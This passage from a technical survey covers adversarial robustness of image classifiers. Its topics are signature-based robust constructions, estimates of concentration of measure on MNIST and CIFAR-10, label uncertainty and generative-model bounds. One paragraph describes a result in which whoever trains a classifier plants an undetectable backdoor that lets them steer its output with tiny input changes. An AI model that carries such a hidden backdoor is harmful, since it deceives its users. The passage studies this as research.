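The new classifier recovers the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns h(x). Otherwise, it reports tampering and gives no label, which counts as a failed attack.

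Suppose x is 100 fair bits and h has an error rate of 1%. The signature has 256 bits, and the encoded key has 10,000 bits and can be decoded after up to 1,000 flips. For at least 99% of the original strings, an unbounded attacker can find an error within 31 flips, then try every possible signature until one is valid. This attack changes at most 287 bits.

An efficient attacker can do only the first part. For 99% of the original strings, MUCIO finds an error within 61 flips, if the attacker has the ground truth. But the altered string needs a new signature, and producing one without the secret key would break the signature scheme. The attacker could substitute a verification key whose secret key they know, but this would take more than 1,000 flips. With a budget of 1,000 flips, the efficient attacker can therefore raise the error only negligibly above 1%.

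Garg and colleagues first considered using one key pair for the whole task. The learner would then have needed the verification key as well as its training examples, and only someone with the secret key could have drawn new inputs. With a fresh pair for every input, anyone can sample from the distribution. The attacker therefore has a sampling oracle, but still fails.

The attack fails because the signature depends on x. When coordinates are independent, MUCIO can change one without changing the later ones, but changing x makes the existing signature invalid. An attacker who could intervene before the signing step, as in Etesami and colleagues' extension to random processes, would get a valid signature for the altered string. An evasion attacker can't do this because it receives the input after signing.

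The construction authenticates the input but leaves h as vulnerable as before. An attacker can also make the classifier refuse to answer by corrupting the signature, which may take only one flip. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a system reading traffic signs must give an answer, so they provide a second construction without an alarm.

In the second construction, each input contains an encoded string, an encoded verification key and n copies of a signature, which is valid only if the label is 1. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker therefore has to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1, and has to spoil all n copies or make more changes than one of the codes can correct to turn a 1 into a 0. An efficient attacker with a budget below the codes' limits almost never succeeds. A computationally unbounded attacker can forge one copy whenever the label is 0,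 which raises the error from 0 to 1/2. But this construction cannot protect an arbitrary existing task, because the label depends only on whether the string has a valid signature.

The first construction also works on tasks for which no efficient learner can produce a robust classifier. Such tasks exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even with the signatures added, every efficient learner produces a classifier that an unbounded attacker can defeat almost every time, but there is a classifier that resists efficient attackers.

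### Hardness is also necessary

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones, some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, must be hard on average. The proof draws training data, trains a classifier and draws a test input. It then encodes the search for an adversarial example within the permitted distance as a logical formula, so that any assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula describes such an example. If adversarial examples often exist but efficient attackers often miss them, the formulas are often satisfiable but hard to satisfy. Combining many of these formulas produces new ones that are almost always satisfiable but that efficient algorithms almost never solve.

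The converse requires that the learner run in polynomial time, that inputs be easy to sample, and that distances be easy to check. It does not show that such a gap would be enough to build cryptographic tools such as signatures. Garg and colleagues left that question open.

### When cryptography helps the attacker

Cryptography can also make a classifier easier to attack. Lange and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, in which whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it. The attacker can then control the classifier's answer by making a tiny change to an input. Computational hardness hides these adversarial examples from the user, who has no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

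*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) uses public-key encryption to modify any classification task so that a single attack defeats every defender within a given resource limit. The attacker sends a batch of inputs that these defenders mostly get wrong and cannot distinguish from ordinary inputs. Unlike in MUCIO's attack, the inputs don't have to be close to any particular original. Signatures, by contrast, can be used to modify any task so that it can be defended.

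For classification in general, Gluch and colleagues prove that either one attack defeats every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources, or one defence withstands every attacker weaker by the same margin. Ignoring constants, a party with 10²⁴ operations would face opponents with fewer than 10¹². The result applies to any task that can be learned with somewhat fewer than the square root of the larger party's resources. This protection is much more modest than in Garg and colleagues' construction, where the defender only has to check a signature that no polynomial-time attacker can forge.

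The result does not extend to tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct such a task on which neither side can guarantee a win when the resource gap is slightly less than quadratic. The defender can still succeed by doing more computation after seeing the attacker's inputs, instead of relying only on a model published in advance.

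## Estimating concentration from image datasets

The theorems on product distributions do not cover photographs. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so researchers have to use samples to determine whether it is concentrated.

Given m images, an error rate ε and a radius r, the task is to find the set of probability at least ε whose r-neighbourhood has the lowest probability. That lowest probability is the concentration function. One minus it is the intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier with error rate at least ε can have.

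### Why a search over all sets overfits

The simplest approach replaces each probability with a share of the sample and then searches for the best set. It fails for any continuous distribution. In a sample of 30,000 points from an isotropic Gaussian with 784 coordinates, each of variance 1, even the closest two points are about 3 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Any 1,500 of these points form a set S that contains 5% of the sample, and expanding S by r = 1 reaches none of the other points, so the estimate of the concentration function is 5%. The true value is 26%. The estimate is too low because S has probability zero under the Gaussian, and the sets considered must have probability at least 5%.

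Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, avoid this by searching only a limited family of sets. The family must be simple enough that, in a large sample, the fraction of points in every set and in its r-neighbourhood is close to the true probability.

Suppose that all these shares are within γ of the true probabilities. Let h(ε) be the lowest probability that the r-neighbourhood of a set in the family can have, over sets of probability at least ε, and let ĥ(ε) be the corresponding minimum in the sample. Then

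h(ε − γ) − γ ≤ ĥ(ε) ≤ h(ε + γ) + γ.

The left-hand inequality follows from considering the set that looks best in the sample. Its true probability is at least ε − γ, so its neighbourhood has true probability at least h(ε − γ), and the neighbourhood's share of the sample is at most γ lower. The right-hand inequality follows in the same way from the set that is truly best at ε + γ.

The condition on neighbourhoods rules out some natural families, such as the sets that a neural network of a given size can define. Learning theory has bounds of this kind for these sets, but not for their r-neighbourhoods. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets anyway, and found that the regions looked robust on the training images but were much less robust on new ones.

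### The convergence theorem

A fixed family will usually miss the best set. The convergence theorem therefore uses a sequence of families that grow richer with a complexity parameter T, such as the number of rectangles, and a sample size m(T) and tolerance γ(T) that change with it. It has four conditions:

1. The probability that some set in the family has a sampling error of γ(T) or more shrinks fast enough that its sum over all T is finite.
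2. The same is true of the r-neighbourhoods.
3. γ(T) approaches 0.
4. The best value within the family approaches the true concentration function.

If the concentration function is also continuous at ε, the estimate converges to it with probability 1. The first two conditions ensure that large sampling errors happen only finitely many times, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma. A richer family makes the fourth condition easier to meet but the first two harder, so the sample has to grow faster than the family. For the two families in the paper, T⁴ samples are enough.

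The theorem concerns the limit, and real datasets are far from it. For ten rectangles and images of 784 pixels, the bound in the proof requires about 630 billion images to guarantee an error below one percentage point, while MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits of that size, has 70,000.

The published numbers are more trustworthy than this suggests, because the researchers checked each region on images they hadn't used to find it. Checking one fixed region takes far fewer samples than controlling the error across a whole family of regions. With 10,000 test images, the typical sampling error is at most half a percentage point.

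### Rectangles for ℓ∞ distance

For ℓ∞, the error region is everything outside a union of T n-dimensional rectangles, each defined by a range of allowed values for every coordinate. Neighbourhoods are then easy to handle, because widening a rectangle by r in every direction gives another rectangle.

The idea behind the search is that images of one class tend to form dense clusters. If the error region contained a point inside a cluster, expanding the region would quickly absorb the rest of the cluster, so the region should stay at least r away from all of them. The algorithm works as follows:

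1. For each training image, compute the ℓ1 distance to its 50th nearest neighbour. A small distance means that the image lies in a dense area.
2. Take a certain share of the images, starting with the densest, and divide them into T clusters with the k-means algorithm.
3. Cover each cluster with the smallest rectangle centred on the cluster's mean.
4. Widen each rectangle by r on every side. The error region is everything outside the widened rectangles.
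5. Count the training images in the error region, which gives the risk. Count those outside the original rectangles, which gives the adversarial risk.
6. Adjust the share of images in step 2 by binary search, making it as large as possible while the risk is still at least ε.

Points inside an original rectangle are safe because an attacker would have to cross a margin of width r to leave the widened one.

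Finding the best rectangles is a hard combinatorial problem, and this heuristic may find rectangles that are far from optimal. Using more rectangles also causes overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file), the adversarial risk on test images was lowest with about 40 rectangles, but it was still 18.1%, compared with 13.7% on the training images.

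### Balls for ℓ2 distance

For ℓ2, the error region is a union of T balls, since widening a ball gives another ball. A greedy algorithm places them one at a time:

1. Consider every training image as a possible centre, with a range of radii for each.
2. For each candidate ball, count the images that it would add to the error region, and the images that the ball widened by r would add to the region's neighbourhood.
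3. Keep the ball for which the second number exceeds the first by the least.
4. Repeat until the T balls together contain a share ε of the images.

In effect, the algorithm looks for groups of images with few others just outside them. On MNIST, it found a region whose probability grew from 1.07% to 2.19% when expanded by r = 1.58, while the half-space from Gilmer and colleagues' earlier heuristic grew from 1.18% to 3.92%. The two methods did about equally well on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.49, where the algorithm's region grew from 5.14% to 5.83% and the half-space from 5.27% to 5.93%.

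### Half-spaces and the Gaussian theorem

When a heuristic finds no better region, one may still exist that it missed. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) tested the rectangle method on the Gaussian sample described above, for which the right answer is about 26%. The best region the method found had measure 6.2%, and its neighbourhood had measure 89.8%. With ε required to be 50%, it found no region whose neighbourhood was smaller than the whole space.

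They replaced rectangles with half-spaces, and justified the choice with a generalisation of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the coordinates vary together. For any set S of probability ε, and any ℓp distance with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞,

Pr[S_r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + r/L),

where L is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch the ℓp length of a vector.

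The proof begins with independent coordinates of variance 1, where L = 1. For p ≥ 2, the ℓp distance between two points is at most their ℓ2 distance, so the ℓp neighbourhood contains the ℓ2 neighbourhood and the ordinary inequality applies. For correlated coordinates, the linear map Σ^(−1/2) reduces the problem to the independent case and introduces the factor L.

A half-space reaches this bound exactly in two cases, so no other set can do better in them. When the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the half-space is defined by a threshold on a single coordinate. When the coordinates are correlated and distance is measured in ℓ2, its boundary is perpendicular to the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

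### Choosing a direction

Distances to a half-space are easy to compute. For the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0, the ℓ2 distance from an outside point x is (w·x + b) divided by the Euclidean length of w. For ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. A direction w is therefore good if the images vary a lot along it compared with this divisor.

Two simple half-spaces show why the best direction depends on the distance. Suppose each image has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, as in CIFAR-10. Each value has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average brightness of an image has a standard deviation of 0.12, and both roughly follow a bell curve. One error region contains the 5% of images with the lowest first value, and the other contains the darkest 5% of images overall. Expanding them gives the following probabilities:

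| Error region of probability 5% | After expansion by 8/255 in ℓ∞ | After expansion by 0.49 in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| First value is low | 6.4% | 62% |
| Average brightness is low | 8.3% | 5.8% |

Under ℓ∞, a threshold on one value does better than a threshold on average brightness, because the attacker can change that value by only 8/255. Under ℓ2, the attacker can use the entire allowed perturbation on that one value, so a threshold on average brightness is much safer.

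The second row also shows the effect of dependence between pixels. If all 3,072 values were independent Gaussians, the average brightness would have a standard deviation of only 0.0045. Under ℓ2, any set of probability 5% would then expand to a set of probability at least 62%.

Prescott and colleagues search for a direction as follows:

1. Compute the principal components of the training images.
2. Raise the entries of each component to a power, keep their signs, and rescale the result to length 1. Raising (0.8, 0.6) to the third power, for example, gives (0.92, 0.39). Higher powers bring the direction closer to a single coordinate.
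3. For each direction, choose b so that the half-space contains a share ε of the training images.
4. Count the images within r of the half-space, and keep the direction for which this number is lowest.

The search thus moves between directions of large variation, which suit ℓ2, and single coordinates, which suit ℓ∞.

The estimate can still be wrong because the best set may not be a half-space, the sample may be unrepresentative, or the search may miss the best half-space. Half-spaces reduce the sampling error because they are a simple family and their neighbourhoods are also half-spaces. The required sample size is of order n log n/γ², without the factor for the number of rectangles or balls. On the Gaussian data, about 1,000 samples brought the estimate within one percentage point of the true value. For other distributions, no theorem guarantees that half-spaces are close to the best sets.

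### Results for five datasets

The table gives the test results of both methods under ℓ∞. In each cell, the first number is the probability of the region and the second is the probability of its r-neighbourhood. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Required ε | r | Rectangles | Half-spaces | Intrinsic robustness is at least |
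|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 coordinates | 5% | 1 | 6.2% → 89.8% | 5.2% → 26.4% | 73.6% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 1.2% → 3.6% | 1.2% → 1.4% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 5.7% → 8.1% | 5.1% → 5.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% | 92.7% |
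| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 6.1% → 18.9% | 5.2% → 8.0% | 92.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 8.8% → 10.2% | 5.2% → 5.6% | 94.4% |

The half-spaces did better in every row. On the image datasets, expanding them added less than three percentage points.

### Bounds from one side

The probability of the neighbourhood of any set found is an upper bound on the concentration function, since a better set may exist. The estimates therefore give lower bounds on intrinsic robustness. Both bounds are subject to sampling error.

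The MNIST results show how this can mislead. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network with an error rate of 1.2% on ordinary digits and 10.7% on digits attacked with r = 0.3. They used adversarial training, which attacks images during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. A rectangle region of similar size grew to 8.3%, and Mahloujifar and colleagues took this to suggest that the network was already close to the intrinsic limit. Two years after that estimate, a half-space with a risk of 1.25% grew to only 1.75%, which showed that the apparent limit had come from the choice of rectangles.

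A lower bound on the concentration function must hold for every set of probability at least ε, so a search cannot prove one. One lower bound is trivially ε, because the neighbourhood of a set contains the set itself. For CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255 and ε = 5%, the half-space gives an upper bound of about 6.3%, so the concentration function must lie between 5% and about 6.3%.

### Comparison with trained classifiers

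The standard test for CIFAR-10 today is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that attacks every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) includes 98 models from the leaderboard's ℓ∞ track at r = 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) created this model by modifying an existing network that had scored 73.71% on attacked images. The method replaces internal signals close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit.

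*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% accuracy under attack and 91.9% on ordinary images. This result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard because Wang designed a separate test. The defence classifies each image partly by comparing it with the others in its batch, which disrupts standard attacks. Without this comparison, the underlying network scored 74.1% on Wang's test.

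The following table compares the error that attacks add on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255.

| | Error on ordinary images | Error under attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' network (2018) | 12.7% | 53.0% | 40.3 points |
| Best rectangle region of similar size (2019) | 14.2% | 29.2% | 15.0 points |
| Best half-space region (2021) | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1.1 points |
| Amini and colleagues' network (2024) | 6.4% | 24.7% | 18.3 points |

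Trained networks have gained 28 points of robust accuracy since 2018, but attacks still add about 17 times as much error to them as to the half-space. The difference is smaller under ℓ2, where Amini and colleagues reached 87.28% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and the regions made of balls show that the intrinsic robustness is at least about 94%.

Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison are on average 7.6 points less accurate on them than normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. This loss lowers the limit on robustness, because the half-space estimates put intrinsic robustness only slightly below 1 − ε, where ε is the ordinary error rate. Reducing ε from 6.4% to the 0.5% that the best normally trained models achieve would raise the limit by more than concentration lowers it.

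### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

The comparison is fair only if attacks leave the true label unchanged, because RobustBench uses the corrupted-instance definition, while the concentration function concerns the error region.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked images that the network with the 73.71% score got wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the images, and by the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of those 727, the network and most of the human judges chose the same other class, so the network was arguably right.

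Even if we remove all 727 images from the network's errors, the remaining errors make up 19% of the test set. This is still three times the half-space figure, so the difference in definitions can't account for most of the gap.

It may explain why progress on the benchmark is slowing. Bartoldson and colleagues studied networks of many sizes, trained on different amounts of artificial data, and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power is available. They estimate that the human judges would also score about 90% on the attacked images.

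### Whether concentration explains the vulnerability

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. With the tighter estimates, Prescott and colleagues went further and wrote that concentration "is not an important factor" for these datasets.

The stronger conclusion follows if it concerns how much adversarial risk concentration forces on a classifier with a given error rate, because an upper bound on the concentration function is enough to limit that risk. A classifier with 5% error on CIFAR-10 need not have an adversarial risk above about 6.3%, so some other cause must account for nearly all of the remaining 18% or so that attackers achieve against the best networks.

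One possible cause is that altered images almost never occur naturally. A network can classify every photograph a camera would take correctly and still misclassify slightly altered copies. Because those copies are so improbable, the network's error rate stays too close to zero for the concentration argument to apply. This can't happen with uniform bits, since every altered string is as likely as the original.

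The conclusion does not show that anyone can train a classifier with the robustness in the table. Prescott and colleagues construct a classifier by assuming a perfect labelling rule and changing its output to a wrong label inside the half-space. A learner that could recover the rule exactly outside the half-space would be unlikely to fail inside it, and they acknowledge that such a classifier may not be learnable. Real learners probably make their errors on images that are hard to label, and such regions might expand much faster than the best half-space.

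Learning a robust classifier may also take too much data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a task on which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. They also find that the amount of training data is the main factor in robustness on datasets such as CIFAR-10. This fits the leaderboard results, where the network that scored 73.71% was trained on 500 million samples, most of them artificial.

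Another objection, from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, is that these estimates cover only low-resolution images. The paper reports that networks become easier to attack as the resolution of the same pictures increases. But the two simple half-spaces above suggest that larger images would give similar estimates. Under ℓ∞, a threshold on one brightness value gives about 6.4% at any resolution, as long as that value varies as much as before. Under ℓ2, the set of the darkest 5% of images still grows to 5.8% if the attacker's average squared change per pixel stays the same, because a picture's average brightness hardly depends on its resolution. Concentration therefore doesn't seem to explain why larger images are easier to attack.

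Neither method measures Hamming distance, which the strongest efficient attacks use. Under that distance, a threshold on average brightness gives a lot of protection, although a threshold on one brightness value gives none. Under the same assumptions as before, the darkest 5% of images have an average brightness at least 0.197 below the mean. Changing one of the 3,072 values lowers their sum by at most 1, so an image of at least average brightness needs at least 606 changes to reach this region. The average distance over all images is then at least 303. For independent coordinates, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the average distance to any region of this probability by 68. On images like these, even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not stay within the average of 136 changes that MUCIO guarantees for product distributions.

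## Labels, generative models and the structure of natural images

The half-spaces in the previous section give high limits on robustness partly because the search can put the error region anywhere. The search ignores the labels, so the region it finds need not resemble the set of inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two Gaussian clusters, where the correct label depends on which centre is nearer. Zhang and Evans prove that under ℓ2 distance, the error region that grows most slowly is a half-space at the far end of one cluster. Inputs there are the easiest to classify, because everything near them has the same label. A trained classifier is more likely to err between the clusters.

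Suppose each cluster has variance 1 in every direction and the centres are 4 apart. If a half-space at the far end of one cluster has probability 1%, expanding it by 1 raises its probability to about 7%. A classifier whose boundary is slightly off-centre misclassifies points in a thin slab between the clusters. If that slab also has probability 1%, the same expansion raises its probability to about 18%.

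### Label uncertainty

Zhang and Evans restrict the search to regions containing images that people find hard to label. They use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any one other label).

If an image's official label is "cat", and 90% of people choose "cat" and 10% choose "dog", its uncertainty is 0.2. The uncertainty is 1 if people split evenly between the two, and 2 if everyone chooses "dog". The uncertainty of a region is the average uncertainty of the images in it.

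More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. Networks tend to fail on the ambiguous images. For the robust networks on RobustBench, the misclassified images had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for the whole test set.

The restricted problem is to find the set S whose r-neighbourhood has the lowest probability, among sets with probability at least ε and label uncertainty at least γ. With γ = 0, this is the original problem. Zhang and Evans chose γ = 0.17 to match the errors of real networks. They searched over unions of hypercubes for ℓ∞ and unions of balls for ℓ2. They used half of the test images to find a region and the other half to measure it.

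For ε = 8% and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the restriction lowers the estimated limit on robustness from about 90% to about 82%. The best network in their comparison, which had roughly that error rate, reached 66%. At ε = 5%, the restriction makes little difference for small radii and more for large ones:

| Distance | r | Estimated limit, any region | Estimated limit, uncertain regions |
|---|---|---|---|
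| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

These are averages over five runs. At 8/255, the drop of 1.4 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs.

Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the maximum robustness one can hope for at that error rate. But this limit would rise if a search found a better region, as it did with half-spaces on MNIST.

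The restriction is also quite loose, because it applies to the average. If a tenth of the images in a region score 1.2 and the rest score 0.06, the average is 0.174. Nine tenths of the region could therefore be images that almost everyone labels correctly.

Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does, but their own experiment with abstention suggests that ambiguity plays a smaller role. When they let a network refuse to label the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Refusing 2% of images could have raised it to 60.7% at most, so the network was failing on most of the refused images, but there were too few of them to make much difference. Without abstention, the network failed under attack on 40.5% of images. Fewer than 20% of images have an uncertainty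 of 0.1 or more, so at least half of the failures were on images that people label almost unanimously.

### From Gaussian vectors to images

Another approach replaces the dataset with a generative model, such as the generator that Fawzi and colleagues assumed. The generator g turns a Gaussian vector z, called the latent vector, into an image g(z). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives a bound on robustness:

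1. Let A be the set of latent vectors that g turns into misclassified images. Its probability is the classifier's error rate ε.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the latent vectors within distance s of A have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + s).
3. Suppose g is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving z by s moves the image by at most L · s. If z is within r/L of A, then g(z) is within r of a misclassified image.
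4. The adversarial risk at radius r is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + r/L).

With ε = 5% and r = L, the risk is at least 26%. If L is 10 times larger and r stays the same, the bound falls to about 6%.

Fawzi and colleagues used this argument for attacks that change the prediction, and their experiments on SVHN show which step weakens the bound most. If we measure perturbations of the latent vector, the third step is unnecessary. The theory predicts that for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 1.6% of the vector's typical length is enough. For the three networks they tested, about 0.6% was enough. For perturbations of the image itself, the bound is 36% of the image's typical norm, but about 3% was enough even when every altered image had to come from the generator. The isoperimetric inequality is therefore fairly tight for these networks, and most of the gap between the bound and the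 experiments comes from L, which measures the largest stretching anywhere rather than the stretching along a typical attack.

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reduced L by using a separate generator for each class. A single generator for all the MNIST digits had an L of about 27, too large for Fawzi and colleagues' theorem to give a nontrivial bound at radii below 3. A generator for the digit 0 alone had an L of about 8, because images of the same digit vary less. The paper's theorem also requires the Lipschitz condition only over short distances and allows a small fraction of latent vectors to violate it. That fraction, 0.1% in the experiments, is subtracted from the bound on the risk.

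They trained and tested networks on generated images, so that the theory and the experiments concerned the same distribution. One dataset is modelled on MNIST, and the other, ImageNet10, has ten classes of photographs at 32 × 32 pixels. The table compares the best robust accuracy they achieved under ℓ2 perturbations with the theorem's limit.

| Data | r | Best trained network | Theoretical limit |
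|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Generated MNIST | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| Generated MNIST | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The limits apply to classifiers that misclassify at least 1.5% of the images in every class of digits, or 15% in every class of photographs. The limit would be slightly higher if all of a classifier's errors could fall in a few classes.

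The limits also depend on L, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by drawing 1,000 latent vectors, making 2,000 small random moves from each, and recording the largest stretching. Random moves usually miss the direction in which the generator stretches most, so this method underestimates L. Correcting the error would raise the limits and widen the gap between them and the trained networks.

Unlike the searches in the previous section, this method gives an upper bound on intrinsic robustness. A high upper bound does not show that a robust classifier exists. Zhang and colleagues obtained a lower bound by restricting the attacker to images that the generator can produce. Any classifier's robustness against this weaker attacker is a lower bound on intrinsic robustness, because we could correct the classifier's answers on all other images. This would not change its error rate, since those images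 have probability zero, and even an unrestricted attacker could then reach errors only among generated images.

The trained networks were much more robust against the restricted attacker, and on ImageNet10 they came close to the theoretical limit. So most of the adversarial examples for these networks were images that the generator would never produce. The comparison may overstate the networks' robustness, because searching only generated images is a difficult optimisation problem and the attack can miss errors.

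Fawzi and colleagues give a more concrete way to use the generator as a defence. Before classifying an image, the defender finds the nearest image the generator can produce and classifies that instead. An unrestricted attacker then needs at least half the perturbation a restricted attacker needs, but the defender has to solve a hard search problem for every input.

### Whether the generator matches real photographs

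A generator only approximates the distribution of photographs. Fawzi and colleagues account for this with the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance we would have to move generated images to turn their distribution into the real one. For ten equally common classes, their theorem gives an upper bound of about 0.47L + W on the average perturbation needed to change a classifier's prediction. W adds little to this bound only if it is small compared with the perturbations of interest, and it is hard to estimate for high-dimensional images. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing networks on generated images, but their results apply to those images rather than to photographs.

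*Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) checks generators by computing the probability density they assign to images. If a generator g maps a latent vector z to an image g(z), the density at g(z) is the density of z divided by the factor by which g stretches volume around z. Images with very low density looked malformed. Training and test images had similar densities, so the generators had apparently not just memorised their training data.

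A generator trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to handwritten 1s than to most of the photographs. Another, trained on MNIST with every 1 removed, still gave 1s the highest density of all the digits. Krusinga and colleagues argue that these high densities can be accurate. Images of 1s are so alike that their probability is concentrated in a very small volume, which makes the density high even if 1s are no more common than other digits.

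These generators have far fewer latent coordinates than there are pixel values, so their images lie on a surface with zero volume in the space of all images. The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues require a density with a finite maximum, so they do not apply to such a distribution.

### Two meanings of "concentrated"

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) call a distribution concentrated when it puts most of its probability on a set of very small volume, and they prove that a robust classifier can exist only for such distributions. Xiong and colleagues use "concentrated" to refer to concentration of measure, and conclude that highly concentrated datasets cannot be robust. To avoid confusing the two meanings, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls Pal and colleagues' property localisation, and we do the same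 here.

Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier has corrupted-instance risk at most β at ℓ2 radius r. Then at least one class has probability at least 1 − β on a set of volume at most

C · exp(−nr),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

The proof uses the points in this region that are more than r from its edge, since these are the only inputs an attacker cannot move out of the region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that removing a margin of width r from a region inside the unit ball leaves at most a fraction (1 − r)ⁿ of its volume, which is at most exp(−nr). With n = 3,072 and r = 0.01, all robustly classified inputs of that class must therefore lie in at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the region's volume.

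Localisation and concentration of measure can occur separately or together. Take inputs with 10,000 coordinates between 0 and 1, and two equally common classes:

| Distribution | Volume it occupies | Concentration of measure? | Can a classifier be robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the whole cube, with half the cube for each class | 1 | yes | no, at least 98% of inputs are within 1.21 of the other class |
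| Each class uniform on its own cube of side 0.1, in opposite corners | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | no | yes, against any change shorter than 40 |
| Uniform on a single cube of side 0.1, with half of it for each class | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | yes | no, at least 98% of inputs are within 0.121 of the other class |

In the second row, expanding one small cube adds no probability until the radius reaches 80, so concentration of measure fails. The distribution in the third row is more localised than in the second, but there is no gap between the classes. Shrinking the whole cube also shrinks the distance to the other class.

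Small volume is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Pal and colleagues give a sufficient condition that also requires the classes to be separated. Each class needs a set that contains all but a fraction β of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of its probability may lie within 2r of the other classes' sets. There is then a classifier with a corrupted-instance risk of at most β + γ at radius r, which assigns each class the r-neighbourhood of its set after resolving any overlaps.

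They illustrate this with points on a sphere. In the first class, each point's angle from a fixed point P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 radians. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions, the second class lies almost entirely at about 90 degrees from P, so a decision boundary 0.5 radians from P would be far from nearly all inputs of either class. The density of the first class is infinite at P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee of adversarial examples.

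In this case, points between the angles 0.1 and 0.5 belong to the second class, but the classifier with its boundary at 0.5 assigns them to the first. The distribution almost never produces these points, but an attacker can reach them from the first class with a small change. Such an attack succeeds under the error-region definition but not under the corrupted-instance definition that Pal and colleagues use, because the prediction still matches the original label.

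Pal and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with the impossibility theorems, which apply to spread-out distributions. They prove only that a robust classifier exists, and finding one may still be computationally hard.

### Pairing inputs from different classes

The sufficient condition uses the distance 2r because an attacker can change any two inputs at most 2r apart into the point halfway between them. If the two inputs have different labels, every classifier then gets one of them wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes.

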